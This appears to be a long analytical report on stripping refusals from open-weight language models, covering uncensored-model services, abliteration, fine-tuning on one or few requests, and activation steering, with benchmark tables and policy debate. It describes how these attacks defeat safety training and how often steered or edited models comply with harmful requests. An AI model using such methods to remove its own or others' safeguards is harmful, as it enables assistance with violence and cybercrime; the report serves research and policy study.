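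In September 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported on Abliteration.ai, a company that offers access to uncensored AI models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* summarizes the report. Customers can query altered versions of open-weight models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.3, through a web browser or their own software. The company presents the service as a tool for offensive cyber operations, for testing AI agents and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. At least part of the service predates the report, since the company's documentation already described hosted models in May.

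At least one larger company, Venice.ai, preceded Abliteration.ai. It sells access to 144 models, most of them mainstream and some uncensored. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of such models, who combined fine-tuning with removing a direction from the weights. Venice.ai claims the model refuses only 2.2 percent of requests. Hobbyists then made 73 copies of it on Hugging Face. Venice.ai also sells a model altered with Heretic, so hobbyists and businesses use each other's work.

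Abliteration.ai hosts its model, so customers can't edit the weights, but they don't need to because the company has already done so. The company can also see what customers ask and could refuse to answer, which no one can do for a model on a private computer. Abliteration.ai lets customers set their own restrictions through a moderation layer and is working on ways to prevent violence, but it has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

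### Uses, objections and the response in Congress

The company's co-founder, who gives his name as Devon, says that defenders need these models to "move as fast as possible". He argues that a security team has to reproduce an attack to prepare for it, and that a model that refuses to write malicious code can't help. Some cybersecurity firms told TechCrunch that such models are useful for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. That preference weakens the case for a public service, because a firm that can fine-tune a model can get much the same help without making it available to everyone else.

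Other people see uses outside cybersecurity. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that altered models can help catch bad actors. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the Department of Homeland Security supports, said that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann's defense is more political. He says that, as with search engines, a very small group of companies decides what AI models may output, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently.

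Critics reply that the same models are available to people with worse intentions. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert whom TechCrunch interviewed, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to do harm. Hunter worries less about the information the models provide than about the encouragement they give. He describes models that respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and says this could push an isolated person further toward violence.

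There is little evidence of actual misuse. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious. A language model again did the classifying without human checks, and a program built for fraud doesn't prove that anyone has used it to commit fraud. Better evidence would be hard to collect because most people run these models privately.

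The most visible response in Congress has been a demonstration in late April 2026, when House members watched NCITE researchers use abliterated models. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". WYSU (2026) points out in its version of the NPR report that the models and tools are on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. A law against illicit trade would not cover these sites, which operate openly and set their own rules.

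Those rules don't clearly prohibit abliteration. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content directly supporting unlawful attacks, but allows source code that someone could use to develop them, because such code has educational value. Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but that description doesn't obviously fit a general-purpose model with its refusals removed. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models rigorously before release.

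*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 CTC Sentinel article by Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, proposes that developers test whether a model resists abliteration before releasing it, and that obligations extend to companies that run models for customers. The second proposal would cover Abliteration.ai and Venice.ai, but not someone running a downloaded copy at home.

### Whether the paper caused the spread

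Arditi and colleagues concede in their paper that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards from open-weight models, but they argue that it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing such models, mainly because anyone with the weights could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. They add that the models of 2024 posed relatively little risk of misuse, and that showing how fragile the safeguards were would help policymakers and researchers prepare for more capable models. They also report that the method costs less than $5 in computing power for a model with 70 billion parameters.

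Uncensored models were already spreading before the paper appeared. Sokhansanj dates the first acceleration to mid-2023, around the release of Llama 2, and a second wave to that October, after the French company Mistral released a model. At the time, developers relied on other methods, mainly fine-tuning. The Dolphin family began as fine-tuned models, and 10a Labs found it in 30 percent of the GitHub programs that use uncensored models, more than any other family.

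The timing of those programs also suggests that abliteration did not drive their growth. Developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the surge in models made with Heretic. 10a Labs attributes the increase to the maturing of Ollama, which 43 percent of the programs' descriptions mention, while only 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more to these developers than how the refusals were removed.

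Other evidence suggests that the paper did make a difference. According to NCITE research cited by NPR, abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered by other methods. In Sokhansanj's data, the largest growth came in the second half of 2024, just after the paper, although he links such jumps to the release of new models to alter. Heretic automates abliteration, so without the finding Weidmann would have needed a different method to automate.

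He might have found one, or someone else might have discovered the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues cite several groups working on closely related ideas. One had weakened safeguards by removing selected neurons, and another had used steering vectors to bypass refusals while a model was running. Because so many people were doing similar work, withholding the paper would probably have delayed abliteration by months rather than prevented it.

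The word "marginally" is therefore fair as a comparison between the two methods for someone able to use either, but less convincing as a forecast of how many people would use the new one. Fine-tuning requires assembling examples and supervising training, whereas a fixed calculation on two lists of requests is easy to package for people who know nothing about either task. Once Heretic existed, the method was therefore a much larger advance for beginners than for specialists. However, a beginner in 2024 could already download a model that someone else had fine-tuned. The paper probably accounts for abliteration becoming the leading method and for part of the growth since late 2025, but not for the existence of uncensored models or the demand for them.

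### When to publish

The case for publishing depends partly on whether defenders learn as much as attackers. Barez and colleagues, who oppose restricting interpretability research, argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both sides at once. But they advise researchers to weigh the possible harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviors and to withhold them when the harm warrants it. They also recommend that anyone who finds a weakness in a deployed model work with its developer to fix it before releasing the details.

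This advice resembles the usual practice in computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately and waits for a fix. That works well for a closed model, which its developer can change for every user at once, but badly for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall. Private warnings to Meta and Alibaba in 2024 might have led to stronger safeguards in their next models, but Llama-3 would have remained just as easy to edit.

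Publication prompted other researchers to look for defenses. By 2025 some had proposed ways of training models to resist abliteration, but Orr notes that developers had not yet used them in any of the models he tested in March 2026. So far the public has gained less from the disclosure than the researchers who published it hoped, partly because developers have been slow to act on it.

Orr's paper also illustrates the moving baseline that weakens arguments from marginal risk. He defends publishing it by saying that abliteration is well known and widely used, and that he only measured it. Arditi and colleagues had made much the same argument about fine-tuning two years earlier. Both arguments are reasonable, but Orr's baseline includes the method that Arditi and colleagues introduced, and a researcher who publishes a slightly easier attack next year can cite Heretic as part of the baseline.

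A narrower option is to publish a finding without the software. For the refusal direction, this would have caused little delay, because the edit takes only a few lines of mathematics and a competent programmer could have rebuilt it from the paper. Withholding code makes more sense when the difficult part is engineering, as it was in turning the method into a program that works on many models without supervision. But Weidmann wrote that program because he wanted unrestricted models to be available to everyone, and publication rules for researchers would not have stopped him.

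## What removing refusals adds to fine-tuning

People could remove a chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on malicious examples before anyone had found the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues cite three demonstrations from 2023, by Lermen, Yang, Zhan and their colleagues. The Yang and Zhan papers reported that the models lost little of their general ability. The marginal risk of abliteration should therefore be measured against fine-tuning, by comparing two people who both have the weights, one who edits them and one who trains them.

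### Refusals lost through training

Training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning general-purpose chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, lowered their refusal rates by up to about 55 percentage points. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied three guard models, which developers train to recognize harmful requests and use as filters for other systems. They fine-tuned each one on 2,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on 20 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 17 to 0 for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 7 to 1 for WildGuard.

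The retrained Granite Guardian did not give harmful answers either. All 20 of its answers were off topic or incoherent, so the training had broken the model rather than made it comply with harmful requests. The result is a warning to companies that adapt their own filters, but it is little help to an attacker who wants usable answers.

In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) found a milder effect in models that stayed coherent. They fine-tuned three small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 480 harmless examples. The models scored better on general tasks but also complied with 9 of 30 misuse requests, up from 3.

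Deliberate training can remove refusals with very little data. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained 15 open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on a single request, without an example answer. The request was fairly mild and mentioned neither violence nor illegal activity, yet the models also began to comply with unrelated kinds of harmful request. On a benchmark with 44 categories of harm, the share of requests that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered rose from 13 to 93 percent.

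Training on a single request takes almost no data, but it does require a judge model and a working training setup. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces many answers, the judge model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to favor the higher-scoring ones. In announcing the result, Microsoft (2026) adds that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments, and advises teams to retest a model's safety whenever they adapt it.

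### Cost, data and skill

Arditi and colleagues put the cost of abliterating a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, which almost anyone could afford. Fine-tuning can also be cheap when it updates only a small set of added weights, as in David and Gervais's work, so abliteration may save little money. In 2024 it more clearly reduced the data needed, because the fine-tuning attacks of the time required both harmful requests and harmful answers to them, while abliteration requires only the requests. Microsoft's result has since removed most of that advantage, though its method takes more computation.

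Automated abliteration also uses more computation than the original calculation did. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) ran a 100-trial search for each edit, trying different strengths and places to intervene. He tested older and newer releases of several model families and found that the side effects vary widely.

| Method | Examples needed | Other requirements | Reported side effects |
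|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on malicious examples | Harmful requests and answers | A training run | Little loss of general ability, but less accuracy on questions about common misconceptions |
| Fine-tuning on harmless examples | Ordinary instructions and answers | A training run | Anything from better general scores to incoherence |
| Training on a single request | One request, no answer | Reinforcement learning and a judge model | Usually small |
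| Abliteration | Harmful and harmless requests, no answers | A calculation, often with an automated search | From less than 1 point of average capability to 21.4 points |

The TruthfulQA benchmark tests the misconceptions in the first row, and all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited lost accuracy on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop after fine-tuning. The loss may come partly from removing refusals by any method, rather than from careless editing of the weights.

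Neither method takes much skill now. Many developers have already learned to fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, and Heretic has automated abliteration. Fine-tuning can also be used on more models, because some companies offer it for their closed ones.

### Results on the same models

The Microsoft study is one of the few to compare training with abliteration directly. Russinovich and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of ordinary ability the model kept, so a method that makes a model compliant but useless scores low. For example, a model that answers 90 percent of harmful requests but keeps only 80 percent of its ability scores 72 percent. On average, training on one request scored 79 percent, training on a larger set scored 81 percent, and abliteration scored 69 percent.

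The averages hide a closer contest on individual tests. These are the attack success rates for GPT-OSS-20B on five safety benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unaltered | Trained on one request | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 18% |

Abliteration was slightly ahead on three of the five and far behind on the other two. Training on one request did more damage to instruction following, cutting the model's score from 0.69 to 0.59, while abliteration cut it to 0.66. Abliteration did more damage on TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 0.55 to 0.48, compared with 0.53 after the training.

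The comparison probably favors Microsoft's method, because the researchers adjusted their own training to each model family but used abliterated models that other people had already published. Such models vary widely in quality. The abliterated GPT-OSS-20B in the table answered nearly every request on three benchmarks, although *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that removing a single direction barely worked on GPT-OSS-20B. Whoever published the abliterated version may have used a broader edit, and the two studies also judged answers differently.

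Young shows how much the choice of edit matters by applying several edits to each model and measuring how many of 972 harmful requests the model still refused. One edit removed the averaged direction, much as Arditi and colleagues had done. Another first adjusted that direction to limit side effects. A third optimized a broader change to the weights without using a direction.

| Model | Unedited | Averaged direction | Adjusted direction | Broader optimized edit |
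|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 40.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 0.6% |

No edit was best on all three models. Results from repeated searches on smaller models typically varied by about 9 points, so the narrower gaps between edits mean little, but most of the gaps are far wider. The original recipe did poorly on all three models and did not work at all on Gemma. However, newer models were not uniformly harder to edit, and hobbyists had already done better than Young's standardized procedure on some of them. One public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of the requests and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7 percent, with average capability within a point of the original.

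A skilled or persistent person can therefore still make a better edit, though anyone can download the result. Young did not test fine-tuning, so his figures can't show whether it works better than abliteration on these models. Together with Microsoft's comparison, they suggest that abliteration seldom gives someone with the weights anything that training could not, and that most of the risk it adds comes from its convenience.

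### Willing but not able

Attack success mainly measures whether a model is willing to help, but a willing model may still give a wrong, vague or useless answer. Young cites research on models that had learned to refuse *harmless* topics, which made their answers easy to grade after a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks reduced their accuracy by as much as 92 percent. He also cites a study in which abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success depended on their size.

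David and Gervais designed *Ablating Safety* to measure willingness and ability separately. They gave the three small Qwen models 30 legitimate security tasks (such as repairing vulnerable code, classifying a vulnerability or explaining what a patch changes), 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. They used rules to score the security answers from 0 to 1. An answer to a misuse request counted as unsafe compliance if it wasn't a refusal and contained language describing a procedure, whether or not the procedure would work.

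| Change to the models | Security score | Security tasks refused | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal-related directions removed | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction made the models much more likely to assist misuse and barely better at security work. Fine-tuning on 240 examples of security tasks nearly doubled the security score and left unsafe compliance almost unchanged. On these figures, a company that wants a model for defensive work would do better to train it on security tasks than to remove its refusals. The finding also weakens the argument that defenders need publicly available uncensored models.

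However, removing the refusal direction had little room to raise the security score, because the unaltered models refused only 17 percent of the security tasks. The projection reduced that to 11 percent. If every newly attempted task had gone from a score of 0 to a perfect 1, the average would have risen by 0.06; it rose by 0.04. Most failures came from models that tried the task and did it badly, which removing refusals can't fix. An experiment on tasks that the models usually refuse might have shown a larger gain.

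The jump to 0.87 also calls for some caution. Even if the models had perfectly completed every task they had previously refused, their score would have reached only about 0.63, so the training must have taught them something besides willingness. It may have taught them security skills, what kind of answer the scoring rules reward, or both. When the researchers ran the models' code on four repair tasks, the unaltered models passed one in four and the trained models two in four, but four tasks are far too few to confirm the size of the gain in the main test.

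The misuse figures also rest on only 30 answers, from 10 requests to each of three models, so 0.10 means 3 answers, 0.13 means 4 and 0.47 means 14. The difference between 0.10 and 0.13 is a single answer, but the increase to 0.47 after projection is too large to dismiss, and it persisted when the researchers repeated the test on one of the models with different random seeds. Strangely, removing four refusal-related directions left unsafe compliance at 0.10, even though removing one raised it to 0.47. This also held up in the repeated test, so the effect of an edit evidently depends on how the directions are chosen.

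### The same question in autonomous agents

A second paper by the same researchers, *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026), seems to reach the opposite result. It compared four standard models with "less-restricted" versions that other developers had published. Each model worked as an agent in an isolated environment, reading files and using tools over many steps. It had five attempts at each of 30 security tasks, for 150 runs per model.

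| Model | Standard version | Less-restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The less-restricted Gemma 4 31B completed 21 runs and the standard version completed one. The standard version never refused a task, so refusals don't explain the difference. Telling it that the work was authorized and defensive didn't help, and it then completed none of its 150 runs.

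The researchers also gave the models ordinary programming tasks unrelated to security. The less-restricted Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 40.0 percent of runs on one set of tasks and 37.5 percent on another, while the standard version succeeded in none of its 100 runs across both sets. Safety training gives a model no obvious reason to fail at routine bug fixes, so the difference must come at least partly from something else.

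The software that connects the models to their tools is one likely cause. In an early test with strict formatting rules, the standard Gemma model misused the tools in all 50 runs, and the less-restricted version did so in one. The researchers then made the software more forgiving, which eliminated these errors but did not close the gap in success. In the Llama pair, by contrast, tool errors caused the edited model to fail in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the standard version.

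### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is partly due to differences in the tasks. *Ablating Safety* used tasks that required a single answer, so a model that knew a little about vulnerabilities could often earn some credit. An agent must find the right file, use its tools correctly and present its evidence in the required form, and a mistake at any step can make the whole run fail. In one example, the standard Gemma model read the right file and wrote a plausible report, but failed because it named the wrong function.

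The models differ too. *Ablating Safety* compares a model with the same model after a single change. The agent study used versions made by outsiders, who may have altered more than the refusals. David and Gervais suggest fine-tuning, compression and a different input format as possible changes. They describe the less-restricted models as probes rather than clean tests of what safety training does.

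Pass-or-fail scoring magnifies the difference between the two models. The agent study recorded whether each run completed its task, and also scored the run out of five for how well the agent tied its report to evidence in the files. The less-restricted Gemma 4 31B scored 3.91 for evidence and the standard version 3.27, a difference of about 20 percent, but the less-restricted version completed about 20 times as many tasks. When a test is hard enough that most attempts narrowly fail, a modest improvement can turn many of them into successes.

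Given these differences, the two results are compatible. Neither study shows that refusals were hiding substantial security skills. In the first, the models rarely refused the security tasks, and in the second, the Gemma model with the largest gap didn't refuse at all. Both are therefore weak evidence about requests that models usually refuse, such as questions about dangerous chemicals, where the model may already be able to answer and refusal may be the only thing preventing it.

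### Stakes rise with the target's abilities

Removing refusals can't give a model knowledge or skills that it lacks. In the agent study, neither Gemma model completed any run of the hardest tasks, before or after the edit. Those tasks required proving that a flaw could be triggered or that a patch had fixed it. Someone who wanted an automated attacker would have gained little from editing those models, even if the edit removed every refusal.

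The same edit has larger consequences on a stronger model. Suppose an edit raises the share of dangerous tasks a model attempts from 5 percent to 95 percent. If the model succeeds at 2 percent of the tasks it attempts, the share it completes rises from 0.1 percent to 1.9 percent. If it succeeds at half of them, the share rises from 2.5 percent to 47.5 percent. The edit takes the same skill and costs the same in both cases.

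Abliteration and fine-tuning would both become more dangerous as models become more capable, and by about the same amount, so abliteration can continue to add little risk beyond fine-tuning. Even if abliteration does not substantially change the risk of releasing a model, releasing a very capable one could still be dangerous.

How soon such a model appears depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. While only closed models have an ability, nobody outside the developer can abliterate a model that has it. Once an open-weight model has it too, its trained refusals add little delay. If open-weight models trail by six months, society has roughly six months to prepare for models that have the ability and don't refuse to use it, and any narrowing of the gap shortens that time by almost the same amount.

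However, the average lag between open-weight and closed models can be a poor guide to a particular danger. An open-weight model may match a closed one at general programming but still trail it at finding vulnerabilities. A developer can also deliberately widen the gap by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biological threats. A small group may also have to wait until a model small enough for its hardware has the same ability.

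## Steering models toward harmful output

Unlike abliteration and fine-tuning, steering changes a model's activations and leaves its weights alone. People usually steer for ordinary reasons, such as changing a model's tone or the format of its answers. Several recent studies have found that steering can weaken refusals, sometimes even when the steering vector is random, although people often regard it as safer and more precise than fine-tuning.

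### Why too much steering produces nonsense

The effect of steering depends on its strength, the number by which the software multiplies the direction before adding it to every token's activation. In the toy model, a strength of 2 changed (5, 0) only modestly. Along the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 50 adds (30, 40), which turns (5, 0) into (35, 40) and another token's activation, (0, 5), into (30, 45). The two activations were perpendicular before steering, but afterward their cosine similarity is 0.99.

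Later layers rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so at this strength their input is mostly the steering vector, with very little information about the text. As a result, the model repeats itself or writes fragments.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Qwen3.5-27B. They applied a vector that makes the model comply with harmful requests, tested it at five strengths on 313 requests, and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent. The share was 0.3 percent at the weakest setting, 37.4 percent at the third, 12.8 percent at the fourth and zero at the strongest. Only four of the 313 answers at the strongest setting were coherent, so the zero does not mean the model had become safe again.

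### Random vectors and harmless features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues steered models with vectors in random directions in *The Rogue Scalpel* (revised February 2026) to find out how much the choice of vector matters. They tested the models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Another language model classified the answers, counting incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 answers it had classified as harmful and agreed on 94.

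Steering with random vectors raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 percent to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, compliance was 4.6 percent for Llama-3.1 8B and 3.8 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers chose a steering strength that reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU by less than 1 percent, so the model still worked normally in most respects. Llama complied with 13 percent of requests involving fraud or deception, but only 0.1 percent of those for sexual content.

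Korznikov and colleagues then tried steering with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on Llama-3.1 8B. They found that 817 of the features made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests. The most effective feature, which represents modal verbs, worked on only 35 requests. Another effective one represents brand identity. A reviewer would have no reason to suspect these features from their labels. A feature that worked on one category of request often failed on others.

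The figure of 817 is less alarming than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 4.6 percent chance of success, about 991 of the 1,000 features would have broken at least one request in 100 attempts. The successes were therefore concentrated in fewer features than chance would predict, and 183 features broke no requests.

The paper is inconsistent about whether SAE features are more dangerous than random vectors. It describes SAE features as 1 to 4 percent more effective, but both average 4.6 percent on the full set of requests. The reported difference comes from an earlier test on a single request, in which the researchers applied both at the same layer and strength. On the full set they applied them at different layers, and they had already found that layer strongly affects the result. The equal averages therefore don't show that the two are equally dangerous.

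The paper also gives two counts of the features that broke at least five requests, 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. An average of 4.6 requests across 1,000 features means about 4,600 successes. If 668 features had broken five or more, they would have averaged fewer than 7 each, even though seven of them broke 25 or more. That is possible but would be a very odd distribution, so 353 is more likely to be right. It is also close to the 387 random vectors that broke at least five requests on the same model.

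The unsteered models refused every request, so steering could only make them look less safe, and the experiment can't show whether some random vectors strengthen refusals. Korznikov and colleagues also report that an aggregated attack raised compliance about fourfold on average over random steering, although it did worse on one model.

### Harmless goals, weaker refusals

Developers who steer their own models can weaken refusals without intending to. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a scenario in which a developer applies one fixed vector to a model and attackers can only send it text. One of their vectors made models more willing to answer, and another made them answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They tested both on three open-weight models with 400 harmful requests.

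The JSON vector raised Llama-2 7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61 to 74 percent, but it also raised attack success from 0 to 11.5 percent. The compliance vector had a worse tradeoff in Llama-3 8B, where it cut refusals of harmless requests from 2 percent to 0 but raised attack success from 2 to 38.5 percent.

The compliance result is not very surprising, because the researchers made that vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers, so it closely resembles a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON vector is better evidence of an unintended side effect because it has nothing to do with refusal.

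Steering also made existing attacks more effective. An automated attack that rewrites requests succeeded 77 percent of the time against the unsteered Llama-2 7B, 88.75 percent with the JSON vector, and 95 percent with the compliance vector.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The largest changes came when they combined steering with simple jailbreak prompts. Steering alone usually changed the rate by less than 15 points, but in Qwen2.5 14B, steering toward self-awareness raised it from 4 to 42 percent, and adding a jailbreak prompt brought it to 80 percent.

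A steering vector's intended effect is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Steering models toward coordinating with other AI systems or opposing LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack, but the second vector also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap with the refusal direction. A vector strengthens refusals if it points partly along that direction and weakens them if it points partly against it. For one type of jailbreak prompt, the amount of overlap accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2 percent in the smallest model.

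They then removed the overlapping part from each vector before adding the vector to the model. This typically reduced the effect on safety by only 15 to 25 percent. In Qwen2.5 14B, for instance, the average change in attack success under the same type of prompt fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. If overlap were the main cause, removing it should have eliminated most of the effect, so overlap is a much better predictor of the damage than an explanation for it. Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining vector may affect other refusal directions, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found, or that later layers may recreate the part they removed.

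Li and Kasneci (2026), two of the same researchers, later searched for the damaging part of the steering vector without assuming that it was the refusal direction. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, they used optimization to look for a direction whose removal from the vector restores refusals of harmful requests. The removal also has to preserve the intended effect of steering and avoid adding refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average attack success across the steered behaviors and types of attack.

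| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering, with the refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering, with the learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction reversed between 13 and 45 percent of the increase. Removing the learned direction reversed nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the two Qwen models, leaving them safer than they were without steering. Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separate from the part that produces the intended behavior. But the Qwen results mean the procedure must do more than remove a harmful part. It rewards any increase in refusals of harmful requests, and the corrected vectors probably push the models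 somewhat toward refusing.

### Three explanations that don't agree

Korznikov and colleagues tested the overlap explanation on their 30 most harmful SAE features and rejected it. The features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, so a steering vector of length 10 adds only 0.27 along that direction, which is too little to explain much. They think steering instead disrupts the complicated processing through which a model forms a refusal.

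The two groups studied different kinds of vector, so each could be right about the kind it studied. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the refusal direction, so its effect on refusals must come mainly from something other than overlap. Vectors made by contrasting two behaviors can overlap with the refusal direction much more, which may explain why some are more harmful than others. However, Li and colleagues expect their finding to apply to other steering methods, including those that use sparse autoencoders, and the near-zero overlap in Korznikov's features is evidence against that.

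Xiong and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on the first few words of an answer. Safety training seems to work largely by making a model open with a refusal, which it then continues. In their experiments, steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. An answer in JSON has to start with a bracket or similar symbol, so the model can't easily open with a refusal.

The researchers also found that steering moved harmful requests toward the region of activation space that harmless ones usually occupy. About 60 percent crossed the boundary between the two regions. But they drew that boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps can distort distances badly, so this result is weaker evidence than the finding about the first tokens.

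It would also explain why random vectors work, since any disturbance at the start of an answer might occasionally prevent a refusal. But some of the answers Korznikov and colleagues collected don't fit it well. In these, the steered model opened with a disclaimer, in one case a statement that it would not write what the user wanted, and then complied.

### Steering and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Cao and colleagues tested whether steering can cause it too. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, measured the average change in the models' activations, and added that change to the original models as a steering vector.

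They tested six models on two sets of harmful requests. These are the shares of coherent, harmful answers on the larger set:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
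| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model. The steered models' harmful answers were also more readable because they were less likely to contain irrelevant code. But the size of the gap in harmful answers depends on how the researchers steered. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, apparently at the same strength and layers, the rate of harmful answers was 33.5 percent instead of 23.3 percent. Steering's 3.5-point lead over fine-tuning on that model therefore means little, though the gap in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B is too wide to dismiss.

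The claim that steering causes broad misalignment needs more support. Both test sets consist of direct requests for harmful material, so they measure whether a model has stopped refusing. Cao and colleagues themselves note that emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary jailbreak, because a misaligned model may still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to innocent questions. They cite better evidence from Dunefsky and Cohan, who found in 2025 that vectors that made a model write vulnerable code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

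Cao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that any strong vector would have done the same by repeating the procedure on Qwen3.5-27B with secure code. This vector produced no harmful answers on either test set, and almost all the answers were coherent, so the model was working normally. Oddly, the model fine-tuned on secure code did give harmful answers, to 9.9 percent of the requests in one set and 15 percent in the other. Its average change in activations evidently did not include whatever had weakened its refusals.

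Cao's group concludes that steering is not inherently unsafe and that its effect depends on how the vector was made. Their one harmless vector is compatible with *The Rogue Scalpel*, in which 183 of 1,000 SAE features did not make the model comply with any harmful request, although their conclusion seems to contradict the results with random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues also steered throughout the answer, while Cao's group stopped after the first few tokens. Neither study tested the other's vectors under its own conditions, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

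### Random and deliberate vectors

A person who steers a model with random vectors does not need to know how it represents refusal. Suppose each new vector has an independent 4.6 percent chance of making the model comply with a particular request. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 90 percent. For a request with a 0.1 percent chance per vector, the chance after 50 attempts is only about 5 percent. Write access to activations is therefore enough to get harmful answers to some requests, provided the person keeps trying and can recognize a useful answer among many refusals.

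Deliberately chosen vectors are far more reliable. In *Breaking Bad*, a study from the research institute SRI, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) used two published methods for finding a concept's direction and steered eight open-weight models with the resulting vectors. A language model, Grok-4, judged how many of 100 harmful requests each steered model complied with.

| Model | Universal steering | Representation engineering |
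|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
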